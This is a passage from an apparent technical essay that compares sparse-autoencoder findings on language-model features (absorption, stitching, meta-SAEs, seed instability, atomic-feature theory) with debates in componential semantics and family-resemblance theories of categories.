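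For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction marks a property, such as starting with S. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. Sometimes they found two, as in one dictionary that had a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They considered this splitting fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter.

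The letter S was more difficult. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means firing on every S word and no others. But it did not fire on *short*, even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to *short*, *SHORT* and similar forms, fired instead.

Latent 1085 had come to represent the letter as well as the word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is only about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell much more than when they zeroed any other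 latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

They call this feature absorption, and they reproduced it in a toy case where they knew the true features. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one was present, just as *short* occurs only where there is a word starting with S. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along both directions. As with the blue square, one latent firing at 1.41 adds less to the sparsity penalty than two firing at 1.

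In real language models, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect.

The toy case also bears on Sell's argument about markers. The rare feature implied the common one but did not contain it, since the two were at right angles, yet the SAE produced a latent that contained both. So finding a more general feature inside a latent doesn't show that the network's own feature has parts. The SAE's training may have combined two features that merely occur together.

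### Stitching dictionaries together

Compounds and absorption explain why a larger dictionary might rearrange what a smaller one already has, but they don't show whether it also adds anything new. To separate these possibilities, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with widths that doubled from 768 to 98,304 latents.

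If adding a latent to the smaller dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the latent duplicates information already in the dictionary. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity and counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This threshold predicted fairly well whether adding a latent would lower the error.

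The dictionary of 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The latents most similar to it in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding those latents to it cut its error by almost 10%. The mismatch is mostly due to width, since 94% of latents had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size.

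Many of the other latents were modified versions of old ones. Swapping them in usually reduced the number of latents active at once, which the penalty is designed to encourage. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as we would expect if "blue" and "square" had merged. Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching with two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and the other with 32,768, and again found both kinds.

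Novel latents show that the small dictionaries were incomplete. This rules out a floor at 768 latents, but probably nobody expected one there, and Katz could place his floor at a million. The trend in error as the dictionaries grow is more informative. The first doubling of width lowered the average squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, and the last lowered it from 1.21 to 1.14. The last doubling also added 64 times as many latents as the first, so the reduction in error per new latent was several hundred times smaller.

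This is the long tail we expected from Katz and Fodor's argument about world knowledge, and eight dictionaries show it more clearly than Bricken and colleagues' two. The tail could still be approaching an end. All eight SAEs trained on the same 300 million tokens, so the largest had no more examples than the others from which to learn its rarest latents, which may explain some of the flattening.

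### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues then tried to break up the latents themselves. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries from a smaller set of 2,304 "meta-latents". About four meta-latents were active for each original latent.

The resulting parts were often easy to recognise:

- **Albert Einstein:** scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.
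- **Rugby:** sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.
- **Android, the operating system:** mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with their nearest equivalents from such an SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The parts are therefore not just an accident of the second round of training.

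To check whether the parts identify the whole, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. Across 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. A list that mentions scientists and Germany will distinguish Einstein from rugby, though it might not distinguish him from Manfred Eigen, a German chemist who won a Nobel Prize and whose name also begins with E. The test shows that the parts identify a latent's subject, while the residue problem concerns what remains of its meaning once the subject is known.

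The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the original directions, which is a large share for four parts. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space that size the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. So the original latents share a great deal of structure.

The remainder is harder to interpret. It could be a residue in Fodor's sense. The network may have a feature for Einstein that has no parts, along with separate features for scientists, Germany and the letter E that are usually present when he is mentioned. Absorption would then merge these separate features into the Einstein latent, and the meta-SAE would separate them again, leaving the Einstein feature as the remainder. "Words starting with a capital E" looks very much like one of the absorbed features, since it relates to *Einstein* as "starts with S"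 does to *short*.

But the remainder may also reflect the meta-SAE's settings. The meta-SAE would explain more of the variance if it had more meta-latents or if more of them were active at once. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every latent and explain 100% of the variance without decomposing any of them. Some of the remainder may also be noise, because rare latents have few examples from which to learn an exact direction. And 55% is an average, so some latents may decompose almost completely and others hardly at all.

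An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent and saw the effect on spelling disappear. Researchers could similarly remove all the meta-latents from the Einstein latent and add the remainder to the network's activations. If this made the network more likely to produce words such as *relativity*, and adding other physicists' remainders did not, the remainder would be specific to Einstein. If it had little effect, the remainder would probably be noise.

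On present evidence, decomposition yields something closest to Katz and Fodor's original two-part entry, in which markers recur across the vocabulary and a distinguisher covers what is left. This fits Leask and colleagues' conclusion that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic, but it does not show whether the network's own features are atomic.

### Is the penalty to blame?

Someone who believes that features have smallest parts can reply that all these problems come from the SAE. In the toy case, the network's features were simple, separate and known in advance, and the sparsity penalty still produced a compound. This is a good reply to anyone who treats splitting as proof that features have no smallest parts. It explains compounds and absorption, but not the novel latents, which add information that smaller dictionaries lacked.

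If the penalty is the cause, a better training method should help. The best-known attempts are Matryoshka SAEs. One version trains nested dictionaries together. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as does each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the innermost group and "short" is not. If the S latent fails to fire on *short*, the innermost group makes an error that the "short" latent is not there to correct, so training penalizes absorption. A second version nests the sparsity levels instead, so that the SAE has to reconstruct each activation with a few active latents and again with more.

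In June 2026, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six kinds of SAE, including both Matryoshka versions, on the activations of networks that process images. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. They then checked, among other things, whether children were more specific than their parents and whether the two rose and fell in strength together. These are some of the results for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions:

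| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy built in by design | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The version with nested sparsity went deeper and found some sensible families. It put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. But it also put angels under birds and grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because the word *pool* appears in captions for both. The SAE with a built-in hierarchy produced the least meaningful families. Its lower latents were mostly more general than the ones above them or had no clear interpretation.

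Both Matryoshka versions reduced the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, in which the general (parent) latent does not fire at all. A milder kind remained, in which both latents fired but the parent tended to fire more weakly when the child fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues found much the same pattern in three image networks and attribute the problem to how SAEs are trained. They suggest that a less sparse dictionary with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it. This supports the defender's diagnosis, although the evidence comes from images and the fix is incomplete.

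One of their results is weak evidence that decomposition reaches a smallest part. In the deepest hierarchy, latents became clearly more specific between the first level and the second but hardly more specific after that, whereas a Bolinger-style decomposition should keep producing narrower ones. The evidence is weak because the levels come from a single dictionary of fixed width, and the measure of specificity depends on how similarly the network represents the images.

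### An experiment that could decide

We still lack results from a series of dictionaries like Leask and colleagues' eight, but trained with a method that does not reward compounds. The method would first have to pass Chanin and colleagues' toy test by recovering a common feature and a rare one separately, even when the rare feature never occurs without the common one. Researchers would then keep doubling the dictionary width, increase the training data to match, and count the novel latents at each step.

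If the count fell to zero and the same latents kept returning, decomposition would have reached its smallest parts. These would fit Katz's account if they were general properties that recur across many concepts, and Fodor's if they included one for horses and one for Einstein, neither of which a meta-SAE could rebuild from the other latents. If the count never fell towards zero, each doubling would add support for Bolinger's forecast, though no finite series could prove that splitting goes on for ever.

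## Is there one correct set of parts?

Even if decomposition ends in smallest parts, two analysts might arrive at different ones. The anthropologist Robbins Burling (1964) argued in *Cognition and Componential Analysis* that this was a serious problem for componential semantics, because many different analyses fit the same few words. The article's subtitle, "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?", refers to whether analysts discover distinctions that speakers really draw or invent rules that happen to work.

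### Ninety-six analyses of four words

Burling's condition for an analysis was modest. Each component has to sort the terms into contrasting groups, and every term must differ from every other in at least one component. A small case shows how little this rules out:

| | Sex | Generation | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | male | senior | even |
| mother | female | senior | odd |
| son | male | junior | odd |
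| daughter | female | junior | even |

The last column records whether the number of labels that apply to the relative, out of "female" and "junior", is odd or even. Any two columns are enough to identify all four terms, so there are already three two-component analyses. Goodenough needed an odd-or-even variable of this kind for the kinship terms of Moala, even though such a variable looks contrived.

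Four more ways of dividing the terms in two each set one term apart from the rest. They allow another 16 analyses in which all three components are necessary. If we also allow unnecessary components, the total is 96 for four terms and 31,692 for five.

These totals, calculated here from Burling's condition, count only two-way components that apply to every term. Burling also considered complications that raise the number further, such as words with more than one meaning. According to the summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, he suspected there might be hundreds of possible analyses of the disease terms that Charles Frake had studied in the Philippines. He thought anthropologists should be content to predict which word people apply to which object and stop claiming to describe how people think.

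### Is a brother more like a father or an uncle?

The anthropologist Dell Hymes replied that the number of logical possibilities matters only if they are all equally likely. Extra assumptions can also reduce that number. Kirk and Boyd studied a related problem, the number of ways a language could group kinds of sibling under different words. A few assumptions about what a word can mean cut the total from 4,140 to 146, and the 23 Polynesian languages in their sample used only five of those. Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, proposed a different restriction, defining kin terms only with meanings that every language can express.

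In 1964, A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade tried to choose by experiment between their own analysis of English kin terms and one that Anthony Wallace and John Atkins had published in 1960. They reasoned that if components make up the meaning of a word, people should find two words more alike the more components they share. Both analyses assign the right word to every relative, but they classify *brother* differently. Wallace and Atkins put brothers in the same line-of-descent category as uncles, so a brother differs from an uncle only in generation but from a father in both generation and category. Romney and D'Andrade put brothers with fathers, so a brother differs from a father only in generation but from an uncle in both.

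Romney and D'Andrade showed people three terms at a time, from a set of eight for male relatives, and asked which was the most different in meaning. The pairs that people most often left together always differed by one component in Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, but sometimes by more than one in Wallace and Atkins's. Two later studies using other techniques also supported Romney and D'Andrade's components.

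This experiment is a good answer to the claim that nothing could favour one analysis over another. But it compared only two analyses, and a third might have done better than either. It also doesn't show that speakers use the components of the winning analysis. In a 1974 study, informants worked out relationships by tracing a chain of relatives, such as "mother's brother", not by checking a list of properties.

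### Changing only the seed

Reconstruction alone guides an SAE no better than Burling's condition guided anthropologists. Suppose the activations all lie in a plane. If we allow negative strengths, any two non-parallel directions in the plane can rebuild every activation exactly, so we cannot tell from accuracy which two the network uses.

Sparsity can sometimes pick out the right directions. If every text contains either citations or Arabic but never both, the activations lie on two lines, and only the directions along those lines can rebuild each activation with one active latent. But if every text contains both in varying amounts, the activations spread out between the lines. Many pairs of directions can then rebuild them with two active latents, and sparsity doesn't favour the right pair. So we should expect SAEs that reconstruct equally well to have different latents, especially for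 features that usually occur together.

One easy check is to train the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several kinds of SAE on three language models. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model really uses, which is close to the position Burling recommended to anthropologists.

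Other researchers have found both more agreement and less. Leask and colleagues' equal-sized GPT-2 dictionaries shared nearly all their latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve equations from physics, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers count matches. A common method pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and accepts a pair if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter count that requires both the latent's direction and the weights that determine when it is active to match.

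### The latents that come back

An overall percentage doesn't show whether all latents are somewhat unreliable or only some are unreliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. Many latents had a match in nearly every other SAE, a smaller group had matches in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

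Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings.

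The individual directions of the unstable latents do not recur in other SAEs, but the space they span together largely does, so these latents are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different SAEs often find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. This is the plane example in more dimensions, and it is what Burling's objection would lead us to expect. But in these dictionaries it applies to a minority of latents, and to the ones that matter least.

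Researchers can also make dictionaries agree more often. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize new SAEs. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method increased agreement between SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

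The number of active latents also affects how much SAEs agree. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents agreed more as they trained on more text, while SAEs with 256 hardly agreed, however much text they had. Statistics from a single run also predicted which latents would return in other runs, so researchers may not need dozens of runs to find the reliable ones.

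Higher agreement between SAEs is evidence for a correct dictionary only if it is caused by the network being studied. *Aligned Training* attributes the gains of an earlier remedy, archetypal SAEs, to starting the compared SAEs from the same initial values. Two SAEs that start the same may well end up alike whatever the network contains.

### A theory in which the answer is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can disagree this much even if there is a single correct dictionary. Their starting point is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text x, the network's vector f(x) is

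f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The a's are fixed directions and the z's are their strengths, which are never negative. The number of features, M, can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but at most K strengths are above zero for any one text. The directions must also be such that no combination of 2K or fewer comes close to cancelling out. If two different sets of K strengths gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that did cancel, so each vector has only one description in this dictionary.

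Peng and colleagues then ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same vectors. They prove that, if the features combine freely enough, every rival is either the same or less economical:

- A rival with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order.
- No rival can describe every text with fewer than K active features.
- A rival with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some text.

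"Freely enough" means that every set of K features occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary independently. The earlier example of coloured shapes doesn't meet this condition, because every colour and shape in it had a strength of 1. Its nine latents can therefore describe each coloured shape with one latent instead of two without contradicting the theorem. If "blue" could be strong while "square" was weak, a single "blue square" latent would no longer reconstruct the activation exactly.

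This also explains why Burling's problem was so severe. Four kin terms with fixed components provide only four combinations, far too few to single out an analysis. A language model can read a practically unlimited variety of texts, but the condition is still very demanding because it covers every set of K features, including sets that nobody would write about together. The theorem also assumes that the correct dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might find the conclusion strong enough to count against that assumption.

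### Sidewalks and trees

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove the recovery principle, that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of the true features, or atoms, starting with the most common.

They explain it with the example of someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. In a very small vocabulary, a single word for both, "sidewalktree", might be useful. But describing a tree with no sidewalk would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up just as much room and allow shorter descriptions. A larger vocabulary should therefore use the ordinary words.

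The result guarantees recovery of an atom if the atom is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than this in simulations. The result also requires that the SAE use the right number of active latents and that each atom sometimes occur without each of the others.

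Hierarchies break this last requirement, because *short* never occurs without "starts with S". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for them, but it recovers only when each feature is active, not its exact direction. Let z₁ and a₁ be the strength and direction of "starts with S", and z₂ and a₂ those of "short". Then for any positive λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides give the same activation with the same two features active, but they use different directions for "short". So even if the theory is right, such a feature has infinitely many equally good directions.

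### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. One came from Google's Gemini family, and the other, Nemotron, was based on Llama. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

They first predicted that many latents in a small dictionary would also appear in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies. This counts against the view that larger dictionaries only replace broad latents with narrower ones. It doesn't establish a smallest part, because it measures how many old latents remain, not how many new ones larger dictionaries add.

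They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five collections of text. For comparison, they used principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At most 15% of those matched, and the median was 1%. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because components that explain similar amounts of variation can change direction a lot when the data change slightly.

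The figures are surprisingly close to Paulo and Belrose's 30%, and the 0.7 threshold also comes from their work. Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed and expected to recover almost all of a true dictionary, so 30% looked low. For Peng and colleagues, 26% looked high because they changed the texts and expected very little overlap if there were no true features. The recovery principle allows both results because it guarantees agreement only about common features, which makes the theory hard to refute with a single percentage.

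The remaining prediction was that a large enough dictionary would have latents for both a general feature and its more specific cases. Peng and colleagues checked this with word prefixes, places and species. On average, SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases a general latent disappeared and then came back. This table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which Gemini's best latent for the letter "a" was active:

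| Latents in dictionary | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the general feature splits permanently.

But the larger dictionaries in this series also had more active latents per text, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number, the dip disappeared. They accept that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This explanation supports their view that splitting is a fault of the SAE rather than a property of the network, but it removes the most striking evidence that width alone recovers lost features.

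The matching threshold is another weakness. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so a latent could match one latent in a larger dictionary and another in a still larger one when those two are at right angles to each other. Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds and a stricter way of pairing latents, but every version depends on some rule for what counts as the same part. They also studied only embedding models, and suggest testing the activations inside other language models.

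### Agreement between models

If features reflected only how one network happened to turn out, different networks should share few of them. Peng and colleagues compared their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by looking for latents that rose and fell together across the same texts. They could not compare directions, because the two networks' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Of about 131,000 latents, about 11,000 matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 with at least 0.5. The matches include specialised subjects such as trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch.

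They suggest that networks may be learning from a common stock of "platonic atoms", with larger networks learning more of it. The evidence so far also fits a more modest explanation. Both dictionaries came from the same collection of texts, and if that collection contains many passages about milkvetch, any reasonable method might find a milkvetch latent in both models. In that case, the shared latents would reflect the content of the texts more than how the networks represent it.

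*Condensation* (2025), by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, treats structure in the data as what analysts should agree on. In this theory, an analyst stores each concept together with its scope, the parts of the data it is about. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a list of three words will name fruits or metals. Each word in a fruit list is *apple* or *pear*, and each word in a metal list is *iron* or *zinc*, with equal chances. An analyst who stores the words separately needs two bits for each, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. To answer a question about the first two words, this analyst reads four bits, including the topic twice. An analyst who stores the topic once, with all three words as its scope, reads only three bits.

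Eisenstat proves that any two analysts who keep such costs low enough for every possible question must store nearly the same information at each scope, provided we also count what they store at wider scopes. So both will store the topic and attach it to all three words.

The theorem doesn't require them to divide the information in the same way. Sex and generation together identify each of Burling's four relatives, and so do sex and the odd-or-even variable. Both pairs carry the same two bits about the same word, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Unstable latents that span a stable space may be a similar case. Researchers could test this by checking whether SAEs trained from different seeds carry the same information about the same parts of a text, even where their latents don't match.

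## Do members of a category share defining features?

The anthropologists Burling criticised could disagree about which components define *mother*, but they all assumed that some components do. Kin terms may be unusual in having such definitions. Several philosophers and psychologists argued that for most words, no list of features determines what they apply to. If they were right, Katz and Fodor chose the wrong form for a dictionary entry, and better markers would not fix the problem.

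### Games, lemons and tigers

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and told his readers to look at the cases before answering. Shawver reprints the passage with a commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Chess players win or lose, but someone playing patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win anything. Tennis and chess take different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing, but it lacks most of the features common among other games.

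Wittgenstein called these overlapping likenesses family resemblances, because relatives may resemble each other in build, walk or eye colour without all sharing any one trait. He compared the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap and not because one fibre runs from end to end. He thought it was only playing with words to say that games have something in common because each has at least one property from a long list, just as it would be to call the overlapping of the fibres another fibre. He also denied that people need a boundary before they can use a word. We can fix a pace at 75 centimetres if we have a reason to, but people measured in paces before anyone did so, and "Stand roughly here" can be a good instruction.

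Wittgenstein did not think that every word works like this. He regarded *cardinal number* as a strictly bounded concept, as Hommen (2025) points out in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*. Hommen also reads Wittgenstein's passage on games as mainly about how speakers recognise a game, and less about whether games share an essence. On that reading, a definition of *game*, such as the linguist Wierzbicka's, refutes Wittgenstein only if speakers rely on it.

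Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, attacked Katz's markers using words for natural kinds, such as *lemon*, *tiger* and *gold*. We expect the members of a natural kind to share an underlying nature that explains how they look and behave. If Katz lists "yellow" under *lemon*, his theory makes *All lemons are yellow* true by meaning alone. But a lemon that stays green because of an abnormality is still a lemon, and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

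Defining a lemon as a member of a kind whose normal members are yellow and tart helps only a little. Every lemon we have bought might be diseased, and healthy ones might be blue. Or a gas in the atmosphere might change the colour of the peel everywhere. In both cases people would still correctly call the fruit lemons. Putnam thought definitions worked for perhaps three hundred words, such as *bachelor* and *vixen*, out of tens of thousands.

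Unlike games, lemons may well all share a feature, such as their chromosome structure. But people used the word *lemon* long before biologists discovered that structure. Putnam included yellow peel and tart taste in his own entry for the word as characteristics that speakers associate with lemons, though he denied that they define it.

### What four hundred students wrote down

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have the structure that Wittgenstein described. They chose 20 members each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. The vehicles ranged from *car* to *elevator*. Each of 400 psychology students listed attributes for six of these words, with 90 seconds per word. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added each remaining attribute to any other member that plainly had it.

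In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were little use as definitions, since an attribute like "you eat it" applies to every fruit but also to bread.

Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, from 1 to 20, and added up the weights of each member's attributes to get its family-resemblance score. Other students had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. The scores put the members in nearly the same order as these ratings did, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

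People who hear about this experiment often insist that there must be many common attributes, even when they can't name one. Rosch and Mervis explained that someone who thinks only of good examples will find many shared attributes. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For clothing, the figures were 21 and none.

The method could have missed a defining attribute, because the judges could not add one that no student had written down. It also can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily and rated them as more typical. Narrower categories such as chairs and cars had many more attributes common to all their members than furniture or vehicles did, so the objection to defining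 features is strongest for broad categories.

### Five vehicles and a rocking horse

Features can explain a category well even when it has no definition. Rosch and Mervis used features throughout, although Wittgenstein and Rosch are often remembered as having shown that features cannot explain categories. In a small example adapted from one by the philosopher Renford Bambrough, which Hommen discusses, five objects each have four of five features and each lacks a different one, so no feature is shared by all five.

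| | Wheels | Motor | Seat | Steering wheel or handlebars | Used on roads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | + | + | + | + | + | 19 |
| Bicycle | + | − | + | + | + | 15 |
| Electric scooter | + | + | − | + | + | 15 |
| Motorboat | − | + | + | + | − | 12 |
| Train | + | + | + | − | − | 12 |
| Vehicles with the attribute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | |

The bottom row gives the weights, so the bicycle scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15. No attribute belongs to all five vehicles, but the car is the best example of the category. In Bambrough's original example, every object would score 16 and none would be more typical than another, so a category can have a family-resemblance structure without having a prototype.

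Four things that are not vehicles share some of these attributes: an office chair (wheels and a seat), a vacuum cleaner (wheels and a motor), a rocking horse (a seat and handlebars) and a traffic light (used on roads). Each attribute, used alone as the test, excludes at least one vehicle and admits at least one of these four. Testing for wheels, for instance, excludes the motorboat and admits the office chair. But with the same weights, the first three score 8 and the traffic light scores 3, while every vehicle scores at least 12. The rule "score above 10" therefore sorts all nine correctly.

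A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can apply this rule with a single latent. Suppose the network represents each attribute as a direction at right angles to the others. The weighted sum of the five directions is itself a direction, and an item's score measures how far it extends along that direction. If the latent's encoder row is this weighted sum and its bias is −10, the latent's activity is 9 for the car, 5 for the bicycle and the scooter, 2 for the motorboat and the train, and zero for everything else. So a category without a defining feature can still have its own direction. Wittgenstein's objection rules out definitions that list necessary conditions, but an SAE does not need such conditions to represent a category.

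### Better and worse odd numbers

This latent's activity falls from the best example to the worst, but graded activity does not prove that a latent stands for a concept without a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed what is wrong with the same inference about people.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated two of Rosch's experiments with ordinary categories, such as fruit and sport, and with categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. For both kinds of category, people gave graded ratings and were faster to confirm that an item belonged when it was a good example. The researchers then asked new participants directly whether being an odd number is a matter of degree. The participants said it is not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. People treat even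 numbers the same way, and rate 400 as a better example than 798.

One explanation is that people have both a definition of a concept and a quicker way of identifying its members. By definition, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, which is not a matter of degree, but a child may pick out grandmothers in a park by their grey hair. Typicality ratings could reflect the quicker method and give no evidence about the definition. Armstrong and colleagues discussed a theory of this kind but did not defend Katz, and they argued that lists of features are too poor to describe mental categories in general.

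We should therefore expect graded activity from an SAE latent whether or not its concept has a definition. A latent for odd numbers might respond more strongly to 3 than to 447 because 3 appears more often in sentences about odd numbers. To draw conclusions from graded activity, researchers need to compare everyday categories with well-defined ones, as Armstrong and colleagues did.

### What family resemblance predicts for latents

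If the vehicle latent's bias were −13 instead of −10, the latent would still respond to the car, the bicycle and the scooter, but not to the motorboat or the train. Latents for broad everyday categories should therefore have imperfect recall, meaning that they miss some members, and these should tend to be atypical. Among the members that a latent responds to, its activation should increase with typicality.

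The SAE might also have no vehicle latent. Five attribute latents can reconstruct all nine items exactly, so reconstruction doesn't require one. If the network has computed a separate "vehicle" feature, the activation contains an extra direction that the SAE has to account for. Otherwise, the category may be spread over several latents, none of which matches it.

These predictions are this report's inferences from Rosch and Mervis's account and the way an encoder works. A latent that sums attributes should also activate on non-members that have enough of them. That may be why Grandien and colleagues found angels grouped under birds, since angels also have wings and feathers.

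People's inconsistent judgments about category membership also limit the recall a latent can achieve in any network. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their own answers on such items between sessions. No latent can match everyone's list of furniture, and a researcher who scores a latent against a single list will count some reasonable responses as errors.

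### Robins and penguins inside language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models against the psychologists' old ratings, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55, so the models separated categories such as birds and furniture reasonably well.

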